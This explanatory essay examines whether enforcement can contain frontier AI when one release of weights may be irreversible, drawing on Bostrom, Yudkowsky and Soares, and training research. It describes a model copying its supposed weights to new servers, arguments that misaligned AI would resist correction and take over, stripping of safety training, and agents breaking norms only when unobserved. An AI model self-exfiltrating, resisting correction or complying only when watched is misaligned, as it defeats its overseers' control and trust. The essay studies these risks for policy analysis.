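# Can social and institutional enforcement contain powerful AI if one release may be enough?

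## What does it mean to contain an AI by enforcement, and what counts as a release?

Societies keep dangerous people and organisations in check mostly through enforcement. Police, courts, licensing boards, auditors and disapproving neighbours detect and punish rule-breaking, or make it impossible. Researchers and governments now argue over whether the same methods can contain highly capable AI. Containing it means keeping it from causing very large harm, either through the people who use it or through its own actions.

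The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. By late 2026 these models answer questions and also work as agents, pursuing a goal over long stretches with little supervision. They write and run software, use websites and pass tasks to other agents. The companies that built the strongest models keep them on their own servers, and the best models that anyone can download are some months behind.

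People who trust ordinary institutions point out that very clever individuals pay taxes and obey laws written by less clever people, because a large organisation backs each law. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, add that societies adapted to earlier dangerous technologies by strengthening their defences, without giving governments control over what companies may release. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that one failure may be final if AI is far more capable than people. They also doubt that human law would bind such systems for long. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property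 and all the big decisions, and predict that the human residents would soon hold the real power.

### The system and the people around it

Enforcement can target the AI system or the people who build, sell, steal or run it. The same terms are used for both, but they mean rather different things in each case.

For an AI system, a norm is a rule of conduct that others expect it to follow, such as not touching files outside its current project. Monitoring means that people or other programs check what the system does. Conditioning means shaping behaviour by rewarding some actions and penalising others. This happens to AI mostly during training, when the developer's software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes for breaking a rule, such as cutting off an agent's access to its tools.

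Conditioning and sanctions can both involve penalties, but conditioning changes the model so that it tends to behave differently afterwards, while a sanction can leave the model as it was and change only what it stands to gain or lose. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, relies on such sanctions. It centers on a "governance graph", a public data structure that holds the rules and the states an agent can be in. A separate program tracks each agent's conduct and moves the agent to another state when it violates a rule. Monitors can look up the agent's past violations and sanctions. The proposal aims to make compliance the rational strategy whatever values the agent has. This assumes that the agent weighs future penalties, which a model may not do.

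For people, a norm might be that a company tests a new model for dangerous abilities before offering it to anyone, even when nobody is checking. Monitoring means audits, outside testing and inspection of data centres. Conditioning is less precise with people, because nobody can directly adjust a company director's dispositions. It works through steady incentives, such as public contracts for careful firms, much as insurers give discounts to drivers without accidents. Sanctions are fines, lawsuits, lost licences and prison.

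Enforcement can also work by making the breach impossible, as when a pharmacist locks up the morphine. An operator can run an agent on a machine with no internet connection, and a government can block exports of the advanced chips that training requires.

Enforcement on AI systems depends on enforcement on people, and in particular on who holds the model's weights. Someone has to train the model, run the monitor and switch off a misbehaving agent, and only the person who controls that copy of the model can do these things. The governance graph is part of the software around the agent, so it binds only agents whose operators install it.

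### Weights, closed models and releases

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then refine them for months with algorithms that process trillions of words. Nobody can tell by reading the finished numbers what the model will do, but anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), while copying the weights costs almost nothing.

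Users reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or an interface that other software sends requests to. The weights stay on machines the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, alter and run. Access varies by degree, and Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from models that no outsider can use to models that come with their training data and code. People often call open-weight models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider that label an overstatement, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the data or the full code. The difference matters little for containment, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it.

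The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines "release" as any step that makes a trained model available to others, which would include opening a chat website. The question of containment needs a narrower definition, in which a release is any event that puts an AI system where its developer can no longer limit, watch or withdraw it. Under this definition, launching a closed model is not a release, however many people use it. The main case is publishing a model's weights. Theft of the weights has the same effect, and so would an escape, in which a system copies its own weights to computers outside its developer's control.

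Publication is routine, but there is less evidence on theft and escape. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. In a laboratory study they describe, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity.

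### What survives once the weights are public

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled both for every customer (Noema, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*). In 2025 OpenAI similarly withdrew an April update to its GPT-4o model and restored an earlier version, after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would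 have had to switch to it.

| Means of enforcement | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Watching use | The developer can monitor requests for abuse | Nobody has a central view; some indirect signals remain |
| Limiting users | The developer can check identities, cap use and close accounts | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Filters around the model | They run on the developer's service, out of users' reach | Anyone who runs the model can switch them off |
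| Trained refusals | They hold unless a user finds a way to trick the model | Further training can remove them |
| Correction and withdrawal | The developer can repair or retire the model for everyone | Hosting sites can delete their copies; private copies stay |
| Law against harmful users | Investigators can seek the developer's records | The law still applies, usually without such records |
| Penalties for the developer | A court can punish, and can order the model offline | A court can punish, but cannot bring the weights back |

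The losses apply to each copy separately, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) makes clear. A developer may keep offering the same model as a service and policing its own customers, but this doesn't affect anyone who runs a downloaded copy.

Conditioning stays with a model when its weights are copied, because the trained habits are in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can condition the model again. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand seems to last better, because it leaves less hidden knowledge for later tampering to bring out. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but that one attempt with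 gpt-oss had little success. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Some weaker forms of monitoring also remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that help trace an altered model to its source, checks on altered versions that people post publicly, and shared warnings about incidents. A developer can also study abuse of a comparable closed model to infer how people are probably misusing the open one. These signals can reveal a type of misuse, but they seldom identify the person responsible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual users but a weak one to determined users. Licence terms still formally apply, but users may ignore them. Meta's licence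 prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

So a rule against harmful use can still apply after a release, and those who break it can still be punished, but the developer can no longer do much to prevent harmful use. This lack of central control also makes open-weight models valuable to researchers who want to examine a model freely, to hospitals or firms that cannot send their data to an outside company, and to speakers of languages that the large developers neglect.

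### Misuse, loss of control and the motives behind a release

Misuse means that people use an AI system to cause harm, as when a gang has a model write the software for a bank theft. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, they say, the system needs abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that provides the opportunity, such as access to cloud computers on which it could run more copies of itself.

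The tendency to undermine control can come from a person who instructs the system to do so, or from misalignment, in which training produces behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This example is harmless, but it shows that a system can do well throughout training without learning what its developer intended.

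When a person misuses an AI, there is a culprit whom the law can try to deter. But when a misaligned system causes the harm, everyone involved may have meant well and followed every rule, so enforcement has to act earlier, on how developers train and test their systems and on what operators allow those systems to access.

A release may be reckless or malicious, and either kind can lead to misuse or loss of control. A reckless release comes from people who intend no harm but skimp on precautions, perhaps because a competitor is about to publish first. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A malicious release comes from someone who wants to cause damage, such as a thief who steals a closed model to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with harm. Some cases fall in between.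 Bengio and colleagues mention people who might, for ethical reasons, remove restrictions on AI systems they are attached to. Such a person means no harm but may care as little about the legal penalty as the thief does.

Sanctions are better suited to deterring reckless companies than thieves or hostile states. A company has revenue, a reputation and a legal address, so the prospect of a lawsuit can change its plans. Thieves and hostile states have less to lose from sanctions, so securing the model weights against theft matters more in their case.

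### Two standards of containment

The two sides disagree partly because they use different standards of success. Under a standard of tolerable harm, enforcement works if the damage stays low enough for a society to absorb it and recover. Under a standard of full containment, it works only if no dangerous release ever happens. A police force that prevented 95 of every 100 burglaries would easily meet the first standard but fail the second.

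Kapoor and Narayanan treat some harm as tolerable, and they acknowledge that earlier technologies caused it. In the internet's early years, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage. Better browsers, quicker repairs and payments to people who reported flaws strengthened the defences, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the same approach for AI, which they call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk in the process and want governments to invest in protecting them.

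Yudkowsky and Soares apply the standard of full containment, at least to AI capable of overpowering humanity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about projects that allow no second attempt, used the Maginot Line, the border forts France built before the Second World War, to explain how this standard differs from ordinary policing. If the forts fail, the country falls and "you don't get to try again", whereas a city whose police fail one night still has police the next morning.

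The right standard depends on what would remain after a failure. A wave of fraud committed with a downloaded model would leave banks, courts and software companies in place and able to learn from it. If a system overpowered the people trying to stop it, nobody could apply the lesson. An engineered pandemic falls between these cases, because most institutions would probably survive to respond, but few people would call the deaths tolerable.

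Full containment is also far more demanding, because enforcers would have to cover every developer, employee and thief who could get at dangerous weights, in every country, for as long as those weights exist. Kraus doubts that failures with AI would be as final as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Cheap models could monitor more capable ones, billions of people and other AI agents might resist a system that tried to take over, and visible accidents could push governments to act sooner. If Kraus is right, more failures would be recoverable, and imperfect enforcement would be much more useful.

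## Why might one release be enough?

The argument for full containment predates the AI systems it now concerns. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm or mix harm with good, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy. If someone did, they could not put it back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

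Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants to keep it secret. If he doesn't tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, few will listen, and if he does, more people know the secret. The US government could close every physics department, but some of the banned students would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Nearly everyone would obey the law against blowing up cities, but Bostrom still expects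 nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens to destroy many of them.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

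- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even a universally condemned crime virtually impossible.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

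Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers a general remedy that combines intensive surveillance with strong global governance, which has serious dangers.

A technology can be a black ball without letting one person end civilisation. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city to end civilisation, and Bostrom thinks enough people would do so. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a germ that kills billions after being released at a single point, one successful group would be enough. In that case, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

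An AI release could create either situation. Everyone who downloads a model's weights gets the same capability, so one release could lead to many separate attacks. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) applies Bostrom's hypothesis to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. He uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but he worries that superintelligent systems could find such recipes quickly and that their users would need far less expertise. He does not expect training models to refuse harmful requests to prevent this, partly because some developers will build models without such training.

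### A system that someone need build only once

Yudkowsky and Soares fear the system itself more than its users. *The Problem*, published by their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI good at long, difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently and work around obstacles. Current training methods reward behaviour that looks right, but they do not let developers choose the goals the system ends up with. More resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would resist correction. MIRI expects the system to win that conflict because it would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and never sleep.

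If this is right, it doesn't matter whether a company or an army builds the system, or whether the country is a democracy. MIRI compares superintelligence to "a sort of global suicide bomb" that kills its developer along with everyone else. The system would escape its developer's control by itself, even if nobody published the weights. Cautious projects may stop when they see danger, but this does not stop the incautious ones. Developers also could not learn by trial and error, since a system that has a real chance of taking over may behave quite differently from one that doesn't.

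In the central sentence of their book, which Kraus quotes in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that superintelligence built with methods and understanding close to today's would be fatal.

Unlike easy nukes, this danger doesn't depend on anyone wanting destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page of their book's supplement, that states don't seek their own ruin. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them on an enemy. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead about a leader who thinks superintelligence has a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and who accepts those odds. Bostrom adds that competition could push even a careful developer to take such a gamble, since whoever is ahead in a race might have to choose between launching an unsafe system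 and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks.

On this view, regulating too loosely is also much worse than regulating too strictly. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a legal limit on how many advanced AI chips a person may own. They say that a limit set too low keeps a few people from pursuing interesting projects, while one set too high means everyone dies. They would therefore set the limit low without trying to find out exactly where the danger begins.

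### The argument in five premises

Bostrom's argument and the one from superintelligence begin with different dangers, but they can be put in the same form:

1. Some AI system can cause a catastrophe, or enable its users to cause one.
2. Many actors can get such a system by building, copying or stealing it.
3. At least one of them will use it destructively or release it, whether from malice, misjudgement or fear of a rival.
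4. Nobody can undo the act afterwards.
5. Defences come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

If all five are true, enforcement that stops 95 of every 100 dangerous releases only delays the catastrophe. Punishment does little to deter people who would destroy civilization even if they died too. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and concludes that deterrence would be inadequate against them even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

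The conclusion fails if any of the premises is false. If only three laboratories can build the system and inspectors watch all of them, ordinary enforcement might be enough. If defenders can repair software before attackers exploit its flaws, a release may do only limited damage. Bostrom also allows that what he calls a vulnerability can close once people have an affordable protection against it, so it matters a great deal whether the protection or the weapon comes first.

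### How small chances add up

The claim that at least one actor will fail rests partly on arithmetic. Let p be the chance that one actor causes a release in a given year, and let N be the number of actors multiplied by the number of years. If the chances are independent, the probability of no release is (1−p)^N, so the probability of at least one is 1−(1−p)^N. With twenty actors, ten years and a 1% yearly chance for each actor, N is 200 and the probability of at least one release is 1−0.99^200, or about 87%.

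Nobody has measured the true yearly chance, so the 1% is only an illustration. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Actors and yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one release in ten years |
|---|---|
| One actor, 1% | about 10% |
| Three independent actors, 1% | about 26% |
| Twenty independent actors, 1% | about 87% |
| Twenty independent actors, 0.5% | about 63% |
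| Twenty independent actors, 0.026% | about 5% |
| Twenty actors who all fail or all hold together, 1% | about 10% |

Halving every actor's yearly chance of a release lowers the total chance only from 87% to 63%. The total stays under 5% only if each actor's yearly chance is below about 0.026%, or roughly one in 3,900. Few human institutions could show that they are this reliable.

How independent the actors are matters just as much. If all twenty rely on the same security system and the same inspectors, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one release is then about the same as for a single actor. If one release is already fatal, this is safer than twenty separate chances of failure, even though a shared failure would mean twenty releases at once, because the other nineteen add no further harm. Real developers are partly independent. They use similar methods and face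 some of the same laws, but they have different owners, staff and governments.

The formula also treats all actors as equally risky, which they are not. Suppose nineteen actors each have a yearly chance of 0.01% and the twentieth has a chance of 5%. The ten-year total is then about 41%, compared with 40% without the nineteen careful actors. Stricter rules for those nineteen would barely reduce the total, so enforcers would do better to concentrate on the reckless one.

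An event with any fixed yearly chance of happening becomes nearly certain over a long enough period. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies a version of this argument to AI. It describes a society in a state of vulnerability, where misalignment or a simple malfunction could trigger a loss of control. It argues that neither may ever do so, but that this is highly improbable and nobody could prove it in advance. Planners should therefore assume that loss of control will eventually happen.

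This may be a sensible rule for planners, but the prediction holds only if the yearly risk does not fall quickly. If each of the twenty actors starts with a 1% yearly risk and that risk halves every year, their combined risk over all years never exceeds about a third. So enforcement that is imperfect at first can still prevent a catastrophe permanently, but it has to keep improving faster than dangerous capabilities spread, which is hard.

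### How well-meaning people cause a release

People can also cause a harmful release while trying to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any one member of a group can act for everybody. If the members decide separately, they will act too often, even when all of them care only about the common good. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for the hunting and "a touch of home". Many others could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one person who thought it harmless, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

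In the paper's model, each judge estimates the value of an act and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge then goes ahead only if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that five independent judges all hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so at least one of them acts 58% of the time. With twenty judges, the figure is 97%. No judge is biased, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

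The curse is much weaker when an act is plainly disastrous. If the true value is −3 and the errors stay the same size, a single judge goes ahead about 0.1% of the time, and at least one of twenty does so less than 3% of the time. So the model doesn't imply that somebody will always release something obviously deadly. The danger is greatest when the errors are about as large as the harm, which may well be the case for advanced AI. Informed people disagree about whether superintelligence would enrich its builder or kill everyone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the leader who accepts a 5% chance of extinction is making an enormous error.

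The people in a position to act may also be unusually optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues note that someone who considers an act harmful may never acquire the means to do it, which leaves the decision to those who approve. National law can stop this "unilateralist's curse" within a country but recreate it between countries, because the government that thinks best of the act is the most likely to allow it. The same problem can arise when an agreement needs everyone's consent, since one pessimist can then block it. A single hold-out could therefore weaken or prevent a treaty on AI.

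Groups can escape the curse by sharing their evidence, by voting or by deferring to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975. Nielsen gives the more recent example of scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. They publicly abandoned the work and explained why it might be catastrophic. Such agreements are easiest when the people involved know each other and can talk, so they would be much harder for anonymous owners of downloaded weights to reach.

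Judges can also protect themselves without talking to each other, by requiring a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from zero for one judge to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the paper, argues that the curse affects agents who take their own first estimate at face value, although people often treat it as a flaw that affects any group. The correction is fair, but a company that fears a rival may not want to raise its threshold.

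*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm, and draws on Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's admission in the original paper that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suspect that people remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that earlier scholars deferred too much to authority for other reasons. The objection carries weight for ordinary open-weight releases, where the benefits of many good decisions may outweigh the harm from a few bad ones, but it has little force if one mistake can prevent any further decisions.

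### How many people want mass destruction?

Deliberate destruction requires people who want it and can carry it out. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more able to do so. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has not yet seen data showing small groups doing more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had looked at a theoretical index of weapon lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Hanson also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases, because there are also extreme cases in which strong government goes wrong.

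The lack of a trend counts against the idea that technology in general keeps making individuals deadlier. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI might replace the support team. That possibility is why Nielsen worries about Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. After failing to gain political power in 1990, its leaders began trying to cause the apocalypse they had been predicting, though most members knew nothing of the plans. They bought an Australian sheep station to look for uranium and made several attacks with sarin gas and other chemical and biological weapons. The attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than the leaders had hoped.

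Aum was an organised and well-funded group that wanted mass destruction but fell far short of achieving it. Nielsen thinks apocalyptic intent is more common than people assume, but that most people who have had it were not especially competent. A model that gave reliable technical help could make such people more capable, although it would not by itself give them secrecy, discipline or materials.

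The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists several types of people who might want to do so, including religious fanatics who believe that the world must end to be saved, ecoterrorists who want to save the biosphere from humanity, and killers who want to take as many people with them as possible. Others might be negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of ethics is to reduce suffering, since some versions of that view seem to recommend a world with nobody left to suffer. Such motives are conceivable, but nobody has a good count of the people who would act on them.

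Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of about eight billion people, that would be over 8,000. But most of them would have no laboratory or secret funds, and *Who shapes global risk* argues that very few groups usually have the power to cause a global catastrophe. The estimate matters most if AI makes the means of causing one as common as the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example.

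Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. It might take one such person to devastate civilisation, or a thousand, or a million. Halving their number helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. That range spans about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance of falling within it is about 10% when the possibilities span three orders and 5% when they span six.

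Milan Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom pays too little attention to who is in the residual. He argues that its membership changes, like that of the richest 1%. Experience can push people into it, and he thinks totalitarianism is an important cause. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, mass surveillance could radicalise some of the people it was supposed to stop. But his main illustration comes from a novel, and he gives no figures for the size of the effect.

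Ćirković also suspects that even an easily used weapon would require a minimum number of people working together. If so, reducing the number of willing people would help much more than it would if one person could act alone. If a plot needs three willing specialists, halving the number of such specialists leaves only about an eighth as many possible groups of three. Capable AI agents could remove this protection by doing the work of the missing accomplices.

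### Which premises can evidence settle?

The spread of dangerous systems is the easiest part to measure. Researchers can record how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, what it costs to run or alter them, and how often weights are stolen. To help judge whether a model could enable a catastrophe, they can also test whether it helps people with a dangerous task more than existing tools do. These tests cannot directly settle the claim about superintelligence. MIRI itself argues that theories about how such a system would behave can be fully tested only when it has a real opportunity to take over. Researchers can still get indirect evidence from weaker systems, for instance by testing whether training instils the intended goals and whether those goals last as capability grows.

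Evidence on motives will be good for common crimes and poor for rare ones. Fraud and hacking happen often enough to measure, but attempts to destroy civilisation do not. Their absence so far could mean that the task is hard, that the people who want to do it are incompetent or that the police are doing well. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose every actor has the same constant chance of causing a release each year. After n actor-years without a release, we can be 95% confident only that this chance is below about 3/n. Twenty actors would need nearly six centuries without a release to show, with the same confidence, that the yearly chance is below 0.026% per actor. Enforcers would therefore have to judge safety by inspecting the actors' precautions.

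Publishing an AI model's weights is already an act that nobody can undo. Whether defence comes too late depends on the field. The spread of AI hacking tools can show how quickly defenders repair software, but it is weak evidence of how quickly they could vaccinate a population.

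## Can rewards and penalties teach an AI to keep norms?

MIRI's case against superintelligence depends partly on the claim that training lets developers reward behaviour that looks right but not choose the goals a system ends up with. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet. A more modest question is whether training can make the agents that companies already run keep a norm, however much they would gain by breaking it and whether or not anyone is watching. If it can, well-trained agents need little policing.

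*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as a technique in which an agent explores an environment and learns the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. With a language model, the developer sets a task, such as repairing a program or answering a customer, and has the model try it many times. The score for each attempt may come from an automatic check, such as whether the program now runs, or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. The developer repeats this process over a huge number of tasks.

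The score only determines which way the model's weights move, so the model doesn't receive anything it could save up. An attempt that nobody scores doesn't move the weights at all.

### A norm as a price

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) build on that last fact in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. Their first premise is that this kind of training can affect whether a model keeps norms only through the reward for scored behaviour. Developers now also write their norms down, which is an obvious objection to this premise. Anthropic, for example, uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of the values and behaviour it intends, to help train its models. Baum and colleagues agree that such texts change what a model does, but they argue that scored behaviour still shapes how the model responds to the text. A model that treats the document as binding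 and a model that follows it only when it benefits from doing so will look the same wherever someone would notice a difference.

The second premise is that a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty that a large enough gain can offset. Baum and colleagues use the example of an email agent that negotiates a deal for its owner and must never disclose the private content of the messages it handles. A person who took this norm seriously might break the confidence if a message revealed a threat to somebody's safety, but she would not count closing the deal as a reason to do so. A reward cannot represent this difference because it puts everything on one scale. Closing the deal adds points and disclosure subtracts them, so a big enough deal makes up for the disclosure.

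Suppose an agent gains 10 points for closing the deal and loses 50 if someone notices a disclosure. It does better by disclosing whenever the chance of being noticed is below one in five. If the deal is worth 60 points, it does better by disclosing even if it is certain to be noticed. Baum and colleagues call this outbidding, and perfect monitoring would not prevent it. Developers can raise the penalty when they see this happen in training, but a deployed agent may meet much larger gains than any that came up then.

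For some norms, it is enough to set a penalty that people weigh against the gain from breaking them. Drivers slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it, and most societies tolerate this. Baum and colleagues are concerned with norms that an agent should keep however much breaking them would help with its task, such as keeping confidences, staying within its permissions and leaving the monitoring software alone.

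Very large penalties can also backfire. *NormGym* (2026) reports an experiment with small agents that gained 10 points for each advance towards a goal, and lost 20 for breaking a norm and 5 for a collision. When the experimenters removed both penalties, two types of agent completed the task in 100% and 98% of trials on a familiar layout, but kept the norm while doing so in only 7% and 9%. The penalties mostly stopped the agents from completing the task. With them, the agents completed it in just 11% and 16% of trials, and kept the norm as well in 8% and 13%. These agents are far simpler than a language model, so the result is a reason for caution about penalties but little evidence of what larger systems can learn.

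### The email agent, watched and unwatched

The third premise is that training penalizes a breach only when the scoring detects it. Baum and colleagues compare an agent that always complies with one that complies only where someone would notice a breach, across three kinds of episode.

| Episode | Always complies | Complies only where a breach would be noticed | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
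| Noticed: the scoring would register a disclosure | Discloses nothing | Discloses nothing | None, because both score the same |
| Missed: the episode is scored, but the scoring would overlook a disclosure | Discloses nothing, and the deal stays stalled | Discloses, and closes the deal | The conditional agent earns more |
| Unscored: no record reaches training | Discloses nothing | Discloses when it pays | None |

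In noticed episodes the two agents behave the same way, so any penalty applies equally to both. In unscored episodes they behave differently, but the difference has no effect on how the training algorithm adjusts the weights. In missed episodes, any difference in score favours the agent that breaks the norm. Training therefore never penalises conditional compliance as such, and sometimes rewards it.

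Missed episodes may not be rare, because developers often use AI models to do the scoring. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had such judges check the same response against one rule alone and against a long rulebook containing that rule. In one case, an AI had told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, found a breach when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked the whole rulebook. Almost all the inconsistencies were lenient in this way, and they became more common as the rulebook grew. Training the judge further and making the rules clearer both helped.

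Training favours the conditional agent more strongly as goal pressure rises. Baum and colleagues use that term for how much more an agent earns by finishing a task than by honestly reporting that it could not. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 scored negotiations, the honest route fails and the scoring would overlook a disclosure. At 10 points a deal, the conditional agent ends up 200 points ahead. If the developer also gives 8 points for stopping and handing the problem back, the lead shrinks to 40.

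The conditional agent also has to judge correctly when it is safe to disclose. Under the original scheme, each detected disclosure leaves it 40 points worse off than doing nothing, so five mistakes in the 1,000 negotiations would erase its lead. Heavy penalties and unpredictable checks can therefore favour the agent that always complies, if the conditional agent guesses badly. Baum and colleagues accept this condition, but they expect guessing to improve as models become more capable. They also expect repeated rounds of training to worsen the problem, since each round removes the breaches that developers notice while the rest keep earning reward. Christiano (2026), one of the inventors of training from human feedback, similarly warns in the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

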